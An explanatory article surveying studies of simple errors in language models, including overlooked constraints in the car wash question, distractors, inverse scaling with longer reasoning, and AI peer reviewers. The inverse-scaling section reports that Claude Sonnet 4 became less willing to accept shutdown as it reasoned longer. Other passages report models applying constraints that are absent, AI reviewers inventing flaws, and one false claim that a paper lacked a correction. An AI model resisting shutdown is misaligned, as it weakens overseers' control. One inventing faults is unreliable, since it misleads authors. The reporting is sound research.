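Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up answers that were already whole numbers. It calculated that 4,422 pupils need exactly 737 six-seat buses, then rounded up to 738 on the grounds that a fraction of a bus is impossible. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

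The method can't catch a bad question if every model gives the answer in the key, and some of the sets are so small that a perfect score doesn't rule out an error rate of 1%. All the models tested date from January 2025 or earlier. The team later announced a release called GSM8K-Platinum in its code repository, MadryLab's *platinum-benchmarks*, but nobody seems to have published a rerun of the full set of benchmarks with 2026 models.

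### Trivial errors on abstract puzzles

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (November 2026), LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues studied wrong answers to ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, and compared how often people and models made small mistakes. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. A single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong.

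LeGris and colleagues wanted to study mistaken rules, so they first set aside near-misses and what they called trivial errors. A near-miss is a grid of at least ten cells that differs from the correct grid in no more than two. Trivial errors are copies of a grid from the puzzle and, for people, blank grids submitted unchanged. The table combines the two groups, as the paper's totals do, and gives them as a percentage of the wrong answers that contained a readable grid. All columns cover the same 400 puzzles.

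| Type of error | People | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | Medium effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss | 4.4 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Copy of the test grid | 8.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 11.6 |
| Copy of an example grid | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Blank grid | 2.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 18.8 | 16.5 | 12.1 | 13.2 | 18.6 |

By this measure, trivial errors are no more typical of models than of people. Across all 800 puzzles in the human data, including 400 that the models didn't attempt, the human share was 18.0%. The causes probably differ, though. LeGris and colleagues suspect that many human near-misses were mis-clicks, which models can't make because they don't use a mouse.

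Near-misses make up a larger share of the errors in more accurate configurations because other errors became rarer. The number of near-misses stayed between 54 and 84 in each set of 4,160 answers, while accuracy rose from 25% for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort to 81% for Qwen3.5-27B. Among answers that were right or nearly right, the share of near-misses fell from 5.5% at low effort to about 2% in the two most accurate configurations. Slips became less common in nearly finished answers, but there were more such answers, so the number of near-misses stayed in the same range.

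People and models also struggled with different puzzles. The correlation between people's success rates and each model's was 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between the model configurations. So even though people and models made a similar share of trivial errors, a person may not be able to predict which puzzles a model will get wrong. Both models are mid-sized and open, and the best systems now solve nearly all of these puzzles.

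### Whether simple mistakes persist

Some people see examples like these as signs of a lasting limit, while others expect the next model to fix them. The optimists have good evidence that models are becoming more reliable. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared repeated attempts by older and newer models at tasks within their reach. The newer ones succeeded more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench, a medical test. On three benchmarks, the improvement came mostly from harder tasks, so these results don't show that simple slips are disappearing equally fast.

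Sceptics can answer that when one failure is fixed, a new one tends to turn up. TechRadar suspects OpenAI fixed "strawberry" as a special case, since "cranberry" still failed. One conversation can't establish that, but the suspicion is reasonable because KataGo similarly learned to handle particular rings of stones without learning the general rule.

The two sides are partly making different claims. Every famous mistake could eventually disappear even if every new model has simple mistakes of its own. A weakness in unaided arithmetic also may not matter in practice, because a model that runs code can add long numbers reliably. But the model still has to decide to run code, and Sato warns that it may not do so for a small sum.

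Better tests could distinguish between the two views. Researchers could ask each new model about famous examples and fresh ones of the same kind, such as letter counts in invented words, much as other researchers alter well-known puzzles. If a model improves only on the famous examples, developers have probably patched those, but if it improves just as much on the fresh ones, it has learned something more general.

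Boman suggests finding the cause of letter-counting errors by giving the model a correct or slightly corrupted letter-by-letter spelling before it answers. If the correct spelling removes the errors, the model can count but has trouble accessing the letters.

The same tests would also need to run on several generations of models, with identical prompts and settings. Sato's horizon suits this because it has no maximum score. It can also distinguish models with the same accuracy. Two sizes of Qwen2.5 both got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but their horizons were 33 and 42. A single unlucky error can sharply reduce a horizon, so it should be reported with an ordinary error rate. If horizons kept growing and errors on fresh questions fell, that would support the optimists. If errors on fresh questions levelled off while scores on hard benchmarks kept rising, the case for a lasting limit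 would be much stronger.

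## Overlooked facts, irrelevant facts and overlong reasoning

A model can read every word of a question and do the arithmetic correctly, yet still answer wrongly because it gives most weight to the wrong detail. It may overlook the one fact that makes a problem different from a familiar one, or act on a distractor, a true but irrelevant detail. Longer reasoning often corrects such mistakes, but on some tasks it makes them more common.

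### Familiar puzzles with one fact changed

In a riddle from the 1970s, a boy and his father are in a car crash, and the surgeon at the hospital can't operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The surgeon is the boy's mother, and the riddle works because many people picture a man. In July 2025, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, and their colleagues reported that when they gave chatbots a version that explicitly identified the boy's father as the surgeon, some models still answered that the surgeon must be the mother.

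The team altered a standard medical ethics case in the same way. In the original, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. In the new version, the parents have already consented, but many models recommended overriding their refusal.

Soffer, Sorin and colleagues had seven models answer each question ten times, according to their paper as quoted in Mind Matters' *Chatbots Flunk at Resolving Medical Ethics Dilemmas* (2025). Mount Sinai's announcement says only that "some" or "many" models failed, so it shows that the mistake happens but not how often. Soffer and colleagues blame the mistake on a tendency to rely on examples that are common in the training data.

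Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested that kind of explanation more directly in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. They wrote 812 trivial questions that look like famous paradoxes. In one, there is a 50.7% chance that at least two people in a room of *n* people share a birthday, and the model has to work out how many rooms there are. The answer is one. Models often identified the resemblance to the birthday paradox, then tried to apply the paradox's complicated solution.

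Most of the questions also contained unrelated mathematical puzzles as distractors. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning, more distractors tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for OpenAI's o3. The extra text probably hid the resemblance to the paradox, so the models read the actual question. If it had merely confused them, accuracy should have fallen.

Researchers have found similar behaviour on medical questions that aren't riddles. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* describes it as the Einstellung effect, psychologists' term for sticking with a familiar method when the problem calls for another. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* covers a test in which researchers replaced the correct option in 68 multiple-choice questions with "None of the other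 answers". A clinical expert confirmed that this was then the only right choice. But choosing "none" means ruling out every other option, which is harder than recognising a right answer, so a lower score on such a test doesn't prove pattern matching.

### The car wash question

The question behind Karpathy's complaint about Opus 4.7, whether to walk or drive to the car wash, first spread in February 2026. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a Mastodon user asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking.

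Wunderlich put the car wash question to 53 models for the AI vendor Opper (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. On a single attempt, 11 models chose "drive". Wunderlich then ran the question ten more times on each model, which gave more reliable results.

| Correct answers out of ten | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 |
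| 7 or 8 | 3 | GPT-5, GLM-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2.5 |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, every Llama model |

The mistake seems to reflect a persistent weakness in the 33 models in the last row. The 15 models in the middle rows gave different answers to the same prompt on different attempts.

Wunderlich also had 10,000 people answer through an online platform, and 71.5% chose "drive". That is higher than 46 of the 53 models scored (the post gives 48), but well below the 100% that people assume when they joke about the question. People may do worse when choosing quickly between two buttons than they would with a dirty car in front of them.

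Some models answered correctly without noticing the problem. Two models from Perplexity chose "drive" on the single attempt, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes pollution. One of them, Sonar, repeated this argument in all ten later runs but concluded each time that the user should walk.

The surrounding instructions also affect whether a model answers correctly. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials with a prompt for structured reasoning. When the same prompt was placed inside two longer prompts, the model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one and six of 20 with the other. Only two of the six correct answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. Another five answers mentioned it but did not recommend driving.

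### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model might say "drive" because it has noticed that the car has to get to the car wash, or because it treats driving as the safe answer. To test which, *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the hidden constraint by changing the errand to buying a gift card at the car wash, so the person can walk. A model that understood the original question should now say "walk", while one that favours driving will still say "drive".

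Their main test, CORE-100, has 100 pairs of everyday scenarios. The two versions of each pair differ by a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, that reverses the sensible choice. Human raters checked every pair. Ten models answered each version seven times, and the researchers measured how often they chose the action that the constraint calls for. If *p*A is that share when the constraint applies and *p*R is the share when it doesn't, selectivity is

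*S* = *p*A − *p*R

A perfect model scores 1. A model that always outputs "drive" has *p*A = 1 and *p*R = 1, so it scores 0, although it would get full marks on an ordinary benchmark.

| | Constraint applies (*p*A) | Constraint removed (*p*R) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
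| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

The human figures are inflated because the same ratings were used to choose which pairs to keep. The table still changes the diagnosis, because all ten models applied a constraint that wasn't there more often than they missed a real one. This excess caution resembles over-criticism in reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint but applied an absent one in 18% of answers.

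Questions like the car wash one are the exception. When the hidden constraint was that an object had to be at the destination, the models together chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92% or more for every other kind of constraint. GPT-5.4 chose correctly only 47% of the time. When the question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, models said "drive" 46% of the time on average. The viral question therefore exposed a real weakness, but a much narrower one than a general inability to notice unstated facts.

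Li and colleagues also tested how distance affects the answer. They measured the probabilities that seven open models gave to "walk" and "drive" at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, without letting the models write out any reasoning first. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. Distance should not change the answer to the car wash question, because the car has to be there.

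The hidden constraint made a difference in every model. The car wash curve had a similar shape to the coffee shop curve but was shifted towards driving. Six of the seven models favoured walking at 100 metres and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The models therefore weighed the constraint against distance instead of letting it settle the answer.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving at every distance. It had only a weak preference for walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to make it prefer driving. In Wunderlich's test, which used different wording and asked for reasoning, it answered "drive" in only one of ten attempts.

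### Knowledge that a model has but doesn't use

Models that fail such questions usually have the relevant knowledge. In Wunderlich's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, and then chose "walk".

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaliTrap, a benchmark for this problem. Its 1,145 requests look like ordinary planning or calculation tasks but depend on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. To pass, a model must point out the impossibility and not supply a plan that ignores it.

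Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, passing 54.8% of the items, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. MiniMax-M2.7 came last with 8.8%. The benchmark is hard by design. Wu and colleagues kept requests that a strong reasoning model had failed and reworded many that it had passed, so these scores don't measure how often models fail on everyday questions.

The models sometimes failed even after noticing the problem. GPT-5.5 did this on 21.7% of the items, and GLM-5.1, a Chinese open model, on 44.0%. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time once it had recognised a trap, but that calculation leaves out the items on which it recognised the trap and refused. Including them lowers the figure to a little over half.

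Wu and colleagues then retested four models on the items where each had noticed the problem and complied anyway. When the researchers revealed the trap in the prompt, or asked only about the underlying fact, the models responded correctly more than 90% of the time. They conclude that the models have the knowledge but the original wording suppresses it. This is convincing for the retested items, but the models had already shown on those items that they knew something was wrong. The test can't show whether they also had the knowledge on items where they never raised a problem.

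If a model has the relevant knowledge, a better prompt might get the model to use it. Wu and colleagues tried three prompts on two models, and all three helped the models avoid more traps. Telling the model to check first whether the task was feasible worked best. Li and colleagues had much less success when they tried three general prompts on each of four models. Only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved selectivity, by 0.04.

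The two results don't necessarily conflict. Every SaliTrap item contains a trap, so a prompt that made a model suspicious of all requests would appear to solve the problem there, but the same suspicion would show up as errors on CORE-100. When GPT-5.4 first had to list the conditions for reaching the goal, it caught almost no more real constraints and applied absent ones about five percentage points more often. Telling DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the key object or place was unavailable cut its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53.

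AI graders can also apply a constraint where it doesn't hold. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers using notes that described the constraint. In versions of the questions where the constraint no longer applied, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong. With notes that gave only the question and the correct answer, it made no mistakes in 480 cases.

### Kiwis and other distractors

The best-known irrelevant detail is in a school word problem. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have?

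Sunday's total is 2 × 44 = 88, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. The five small kiwis still count, but some models subtracted them and answered 185. Their arithmetic was right, but they treated a remark about size as an instruction to subtract, perhaps because the numbers in a word problem are usually needed to solve it.

The problem comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), in which Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant statements like this to school mathematics questions. Accuracy fell by up to 65%. All the models tested were from 2024 or earlier, so the result is now of historical interest.

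Irrelevant facts affected models less in later studies. Gema and colleagues found that reasoning models from 2025 kept their high accuracy on GSM-IC, an older set of word problems with irrelevant sentences, even when they reasoned at length. In 2026, Li and colleagues added irrelevant clauses to their scenarios, such as a remark that the couch had a light grey cover. This changed the results for the ten models they tested by at most about two percentage points.

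A couch's colour is easy to ignore, though, because a model can't use it in a calculation. Irrelevant numbers may be harder to ignore. On SaliTrap, models failed more often on items with more irrelevant numbers, and this held for all four kinds of trap. The numbers may not have caused the failures, since items with more of them may also differ in other ways. Together, the results suggest that irrelevant text alone does little harm to recent models, and that the remaining risk comes from details that look like inputs to a calculation.

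### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Developers can improve a model's answers without retraining it by increasing test-time compute, the computation it uses to answer each question. For a reasoning model, this usually means reasoning through more steps. Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as the reasoning gets longer, a pattern called inverse scaling.

They varied the length in two ways. In the "controlled" tests, they gave the model a budget, for example 1,024 or 4,096 tokens, or chose a low, medium or high setting for OpenAI's models. In the "natural" tests, they gave no budget, collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. Their tasks fall into four groups:

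- **Counting with distractors.** A prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asks how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but with longer reasoning it fell to 85–90% on the version with probabilities and to about 80% on the version with code.
- **Prediction with misleading clues.** The model predicts students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study are the best guide, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions came to depend less on study and more on sleep and stress.
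- **Deduction.** The model solves logic puzzles in which many clues together fix who lives where or does what. In the natural tests, longer answers were less accurate for Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek R1.
- **Questions about AI risk.** With longer reasoning, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. Most models showed little or no trend on the questions in this group.

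The paper identifies five failure modes. Claude models became more distracted by irrelevant details as they reasoned. OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distractors but relied too much on familiar framings, as with the birthday question. Models also moved from sensible assumptions to misleading correlations, lost focus in long deductions, and sometimes expressed more worrying attitudes.

The contrast between the companies is less clear than it sounds. On the counting questions with probabilities, o3 tended to write shorter reasoning than Opus 4, so it had fewer chances to go off track. Its reasoning also can't be switched off, so the models can't be compared with reasoning off. DeepSeek R1, which comes from neither company, had the steepest fall in accuracy. In the natural tests with five distractors, it went from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest.

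That drop doesn't prove that length caused the errors, because a model may write more when it is already struggling with a problem. The controlled tests are better evidence of cause, but their results are more mixed. R1 showed no such fall on the counting questions, and Opus 4's accuracy on the logic puzzles rose, fell and then recovered as the budget grew. Opus 4's decline on the counting questions is the most convincing case because it appeared in both kinds of test.

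The models' written reasoning suggests how this happens. They tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, and after considering the simple answer, they went back to the distractors. This habit is useful when every fact matters but causes errors when most of the facts are there to mislead. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, a blog post by chorrocks, describes a similar sequence in DeepSeek R1's reasoning about the car wash. The model reached the right answer, then began to treat the question as a riddle and told the user to walk.

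Giving the models relevant facts helped. When the grade-prediction prompt included eight or sixteen students with their real grades, Opus 4's predictions stayed closely tied to hours of study at every reasoning budget. Longer reasoning did the most harm when the model had nothing to check its ideas against.

### The Overthinking Score

Long reasoning also costs time and money, even when the answer is right. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, combine accuracy and brevity in one number. Token efficiency, *E*, compares a model's average answer length, *T*, with the shortest and longest averages in the study:

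*E* = 1 − (*T* − *T*min) / (*T*max − *T*min)

The Overthinking Score is the harmonic mean of *E* and accuracy, *A*:

Score = 2*AE* / (*A* + *E*)

Despite the name, a higher score is better. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so high accuracy can't make up for very long answers. A model with 90% accuracy and 10% efficiency scores 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 1 = 0.18, while a model with 60% on both scores 0.60.

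Srivastava and colleagues tested 53 models on 14 tasks, including adding, sorting and finding the median. Microsoft's Phi-4 models are the clearest example of what the score measures, because the family includes both ordinary and reasoning versions.

| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens | Overthinking Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 78.9% | 379 | 0.863 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 72.2% | 6,066 | 0.352 |
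| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 69.5% | 6,781 | 0.234 |
| Phi-4-mini | 54.6% | 292 | 0.697 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 70.2% | 3,172 | 0.646 |

Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about 18 times as much as Phi-4 and was less accurate. The smaller Phi-4-mini-reasoning, however, was almost 16 percentage points more accurate than Phi-4-mini but got a lower score because its answers were much longer. A low score therefore shows that a model is inefficient, not that reasoning made its answers worse. The score also depends on which other models are in the study, because it is calculated from the shortest and longest average answer lengths in the group.

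Even the larger models' lower accuracy may not be due to longer reasoning. The versions were trained differently, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus followed instructions in 88.9% of cases, compared with 97.5% for Phi-4, so formatting may account for some of its errors. A better test compares the same model at different levels of reasoning effort. For GPT-5 and the o-series models, raising the effort from low to medium to high neither improved nor reduced accuracy on these tasks.

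Cutting reasoning short can greatly reduce accuracy, which fell by up to about 36% when the researchers limited reasoning models to 1,024 tokens. Some of the tasks are also less basic than their names suggest. The lists to sort or add contain up to 64 numbers, and multiplying eight numbers of up to 1,000 can produce a 24-digit number.

### When more reasoning helps

On hard problems, more reasoning usually raises accuracy, though the gains eventually level off. *s1* (2025) reports that its model scored 57% on AIME24, a set of problems from a demanding American mathematics competition, using about 7,320 tokens of reasoning. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports that repeating attempts and allocating computation well can improve reasoning substantially, and that a small model given enough computation sometimes beats a much larger one.

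The difference depends mostly on how much the extra steps can improve the answer. A hard proof needs many steps, the first attempt often fails, and the model can recognise and repair some of its errors, as GPT-5 did with Vatter's first-year problem. On the fruit question, the first answer is almost always right, so a model that keeps reasoning can hardly improve it and has plenty of irrelevant material to pick up. Gema and colleagues also designed their tasks to bring out the decline in accuracy. On ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, the same models stayed accurate however long they reasoned.

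The logic puzzles are hard, yet longer answers to them were often worse, so difficulty alone doesn't determine whether longer reasoning helps. Irrelevant clues may be part of the reason. In the controlled tests, o3 improved with more reasoning only on the largest puzzles, which were also the only ones without distracting clues. In the longest answers, models tended to test one hypothesis after another and question sound deductions. This variation in method is relevant to how consistent a model is between attempts.

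The car wash question falls in between. It takes only one step to solve, but many models' first answer is wrong, so reasoning can correct it. In Wunderlich's test, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten and the non-reasoning version was never right. But when Li and colleagues told four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to think step by step, selectivity changed by no more than 0.013 in either direction. The models were already running at their default reasoning settings, so the instruction may have added little. Longer reasoning also won't help if every step is about the distance rather than the car.

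## Treating minor faults as serious ones

A model that reviews someone's work has to find the faults and judge how much each one matters. The most detailed evidence on how well models judge the importance of faults comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals.

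### How scientists rated human and AI reviews

Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own peer reviewers, whose reports are public. The rest came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which reviewed the same early manuscripts. Each model ran as an agent that could open supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web. The researchers blocked the sites where the model might have found the published paper or its reviews.

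Each scientist worked on papers close to their own field and answered up to three questions about every criticism:

- Is the main point correct and clearly stated? The instructions were to answer no if there was even a slight doubt.
- If it is correct, does it concern a significant aspect of the paper? A significant criticism scores 2. A marginal one, such as a typo, scores 1, and one that the reviewer should have left out scores 0.
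- If it scored 1 or 2, does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

A criticism is "fully positive" if it is correct, scores 2 for significance and has enough evidence. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper, so the human rows below show two extremes instead of an average.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
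| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The three AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human, but their correct criticisms scored higher for significance. All three also had a larger share of criticisms rated fully positive, though only GPT-5.2's lead is too large to attribute to chance.

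### Field norms, harsh demands and missing text

The scientists could also comment in their own words, and many thought the AI reviewers lacked a sense of proportion. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 comments into 16 types of weakness. The most common, with 54 comments, was not knowing what a field accepts as normal. Another 46 comments were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope, and 37 were about claims that something was missing when the paper contained it.

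One example of the first weakness is GPT-5.2's review of a paper from LHCb, a particle-physics experiment at CERN. The physicists had fitted a curve to their data and taken some of its parameters from simulations. GPT-5.2 correctly objected that the paper didn't list those values or provide the files an outsider would need to reproduce the result. But the expert called the comment irrelevant to this paper, explaining that CERN keeps such material internally and nobody expects authors to publish it.

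One could defend GPT-5.2 on the grounds that a field's norms can be bad and that reviewers who share them are unlikely to object. But that is an argument to have with the whole field, and one research team can do little about it.

In another case, Opus 4.5 criticised an ecology paper for basing global projections on weak statistical models. Leaving aside differences between studies and sites, the models explained 5% to 36% of the variation in biodiversity. The expert replied, "I think the AI does not understand how hard ecology is!" and called 36% impressive. But that praise was for the top of the range, and 5% may still be a weak basis for a projection.

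When a model makes a harsh demand, the authors often can't meet it. For example, Opus 4.5 objected that a study of psychiatric disorders relied on gene data from healthy brains. The expert agreed that it did, but pointed out that the authors had no realistic way to fix the problem. A sentence about it in the paper's discussion would probably have been enough.

The air-quality example is a different kind of mistake, because the fault Opus 4.5 reported would have been serious but did not exist. Opus 4.5 wrote that a paper on future pollution in China had not corrected for climate models' known tendency to underestimate fine particles in heavily polluted regions. Lines 489 to 496 of the manuscript describe such a correction, based on measurements from 2012 to 2017.

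Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to how the agents handle long documents. When an agent has read more than it can hold, it summarises the earlier material and may lose details. That may have happened here, but it doesn't explain every case. Gemini 3.0 Pro claimed that a paper on brain scanning left out its imaging methods, apparently because the passage describing them had no subheading.

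The scientists also praised the AI reviewers' thoroughness. The strengths they mentioned most often were statistical and methodological rigour (45 comments), reading the authors' code (28), specialist technical knowledge (27) and spotting inconsistencies between sections (15). One expert, who rarely checked code because it took so long, was impressed that GPT-5.2 had done so. A habit of checking everything against a general standard could explain both this praise and the complaints about field norms.

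### Why the scores and the complaints differ

AI criticisms scored higher for significance even though experts complained that the AI reviewers exaggerated. Part of the explanation is that the significance score measures whether a criticism concerns an important part of the paper, not whether the reviewer exaggerated the problem. For example, a criticism about reproducibility can score 2 because the subject is important, even if the criticism is overstated.

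The comments support this reading. Of the 260, 100 were about field norms and harsh demands, 16 were about trivial remarks, and nine were about exaggerating small inconsistencies in code or text. The AI reviewers asked for too much over a real issue much more often than they fussed over typos.

The instructions also favoured the AI reviewers on this measure. Kim and colleagues told them to raise only significant issues, and to list at most five, or none if they found none. Human reviewers had no limit and raised 8.8 points on average, and one raised 72. The cap probably raised the average significance of the AI reviewers' points, because a reviewer limited to five will leave out the weakest, although Kim and colleagues call it a stricter bar for the AI reviewers.

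Among correct criticisms, experts rated 66% of the AI reviewers' as significant, compared with 53% of the best human reviewers'. They thought 8% of the AI reviewers' and 16% of the best humans' should have been left out. But on almost the same set of papers, the best humans' criticisms received 570 ratings of "significant", while GPT-5.2's received 260. An author who got only the AI review would have read fewer trivial criticisms but missed many important ones.

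The order of the questions also matters, because an exaggerated criticism may fail the first question, where even a slight doubt counts against it, and then get no significance score. If incorrect criticisms are included in the total, the AI reviewers' lead falls from 13 percentage points to six, with 56% of their criticisms both correct and significant, compared with 50% of the best humans'.

Experts also disagree about which criticisms are significant. When two experts both judged a criticism correct, they gave it the same significance level 59.9% of the time. The study's agreement statistics imply that they would have matched about 42% of the time by chance. Experts disagreed as often about criticisms written by humans as about those written by AI.

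A model misjudges the severity of a fault when its judgment differs from that of competent experts, but experts may not agree on how serious any one criticism is. Averages over hundreds of ratings are more reliable, especially because the same scientists rated the human and AI reviews of each paper. However, the scientists could tell which reviews came from AI, which may have raised or lowered their ratings.

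### Invented flaws in PRISM

*PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reviewer's false complaints waste time but are unlikely to get a good paper rejected if they are all about small matters. The study compared human reviews of 600 machine-learning papers with reviews by five AI systems built to review papers. A small language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, picked out each alleged flaw, checked it against the paper, and labelled the real ones as critical, such as a faulty proof, or minor, such as a typo.

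The AI system Reviewer2 invented about 3.6% of the flaws it raised, and another system, CycleReviewer, invented about 16.2%. Every invented flaw was minor, whether it came from an AI system or a person.

This may not hold generally. The finding depends on a small model's ability to detect invented critical flaws, and a false claim about a proof is harder to refute than one about a missing label. When experienced researchers rechecked part of the data, they agreed with the model about whether a flaw was real in 78.2% of cases, and their agreement about severity was only fair (a kappa of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Opus 4.5's false claim about the air-quality paper was also far from minor.

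Phan and colleagues also measured whether reviewers put critical flaws first. Each real flaw has a weight *w*, which is 2 if it is critical and 1 if it is minor, and a position *p* in the review. The raw score is

CPS = Σ *w* / log₂(*p* + 1)

and the final score divides this by the best value that any ordering of the same flaws could reach. People and AI systems all scored about 0.97.

The measure is very forgiving, so that score is less impressive than it sounds. For a review with two critical and two minor flaws, the best order gives a raw score of 4.19. The worst order, with both minor flaws first, gives 3.49, which is still a final score of 0.83. A random order averages 0.92. Phan and colleagues themselves say the score does little to separate good reviewers from bad ones.

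The clearest case of pedantry in PRISM is TreeReview, which breaks a review into a tree of questions. It spent about 26% of its effort on presentation and formatting, compared with roughly 7–14% for the other AI systems. It found 31.6% of the known minor flaws and 24.5% of the critical ones, while human reviewers found 25.3% of the minor flaws and 31.1% of the critical ones. Since the other systems divided their effort much as people did, Phan and colleagues attribute the problem to TreeReview's design and not to language models in general.

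The number of flaws the AI systems reported also depended less on the quality of the paper. Human reviewers reported more flaws in papers the conferences later rejected, and the difference was largest for critical flaws. None of the five AI systems showed a reliable difference between rejected and accepted papers.

### Why looking for faults produces false alarms

Most statements in a finished manuscript are sound, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false complaints than real ones. An AI reviewer might therefore find as much to criticise in a good paper as in a bad one.

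Suppose a manuscript makes 200 statements and four of them are wrong. A model detects 80% of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 5% of the sound ones. It will flag 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 real faults and 0.05 × 196 = 9.8 sound statements. Of its 13 flags, only about three are real, so its precision is 25%. In general, if *q* is the share of statements that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate,

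precision = *qd* / (*qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*)

Changing one part of the example at a time shows what matters most.

| Case | Real faults flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3.2 | 9.8 | 25% |
| Model detects every fault | 4.0 | 9.8 | 29% |
| False-alarm rate halved to 2.5% | 3.2 | 4.9 | 40% |
| Cautious model: 50% detected, 1% false alarms | 2.0 | 2.0 | 51% |
| Worse manuscript: 20 wrong statements | 16.0 | 9.0 | 64% |

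Halving the false alarms helps far more than detecting every real fault, which makes little difference. The cautious model has twice the precision of the original but misses half of the real faults. In the last row, the same model looks much better because the manuscript is worse, so a reviewer tested on poor drafts may do worse on good ones.

These numbers are invented, and the AI reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study did far better. They raised about four criticisms per paper, and experts judged 14–18% of these incorrect, or less than one per paper. An agent that is allowed to list only five points can leave out the suspicions it has least evidence for. Most of the larger systems' complaints in Zubeldia and colleagues' tests on clean preprints were also not clearly false.

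A model can also fill its list of faults with points that are true but minor. Any long manuscript has an awkward sentence, a missing reference or an experiment it could have included. Someone who asks for faults rarely says how many to expect, and a list of such points looks more diligent than "nothing serious".

Kim and colleagues' data are consistent with this. Their agents were free to return an empty review, but every review contained at least two criticisms. Although the instructions allowed only significant issues, experts rated about a third of the correct criticisms as marginal or not worth including. This doesn't prove the request caused the padding, because human reviewers also found something to criticise in every paper. A better test would be to give a model the same manuscript before and after its authors had fixed the real faults, and check whether the model made fewer criticisms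 the second time.

### Code review

Software developers have had the same problem with automated reviewers. In 2024, OpenAI described an early example, CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 it had trained to find bugs in ChatGPT's code. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. OpenAI could make it more thorough, but it then made more false reports. People working with CriticGPT made fewer false reports than CriticGPT did alone.

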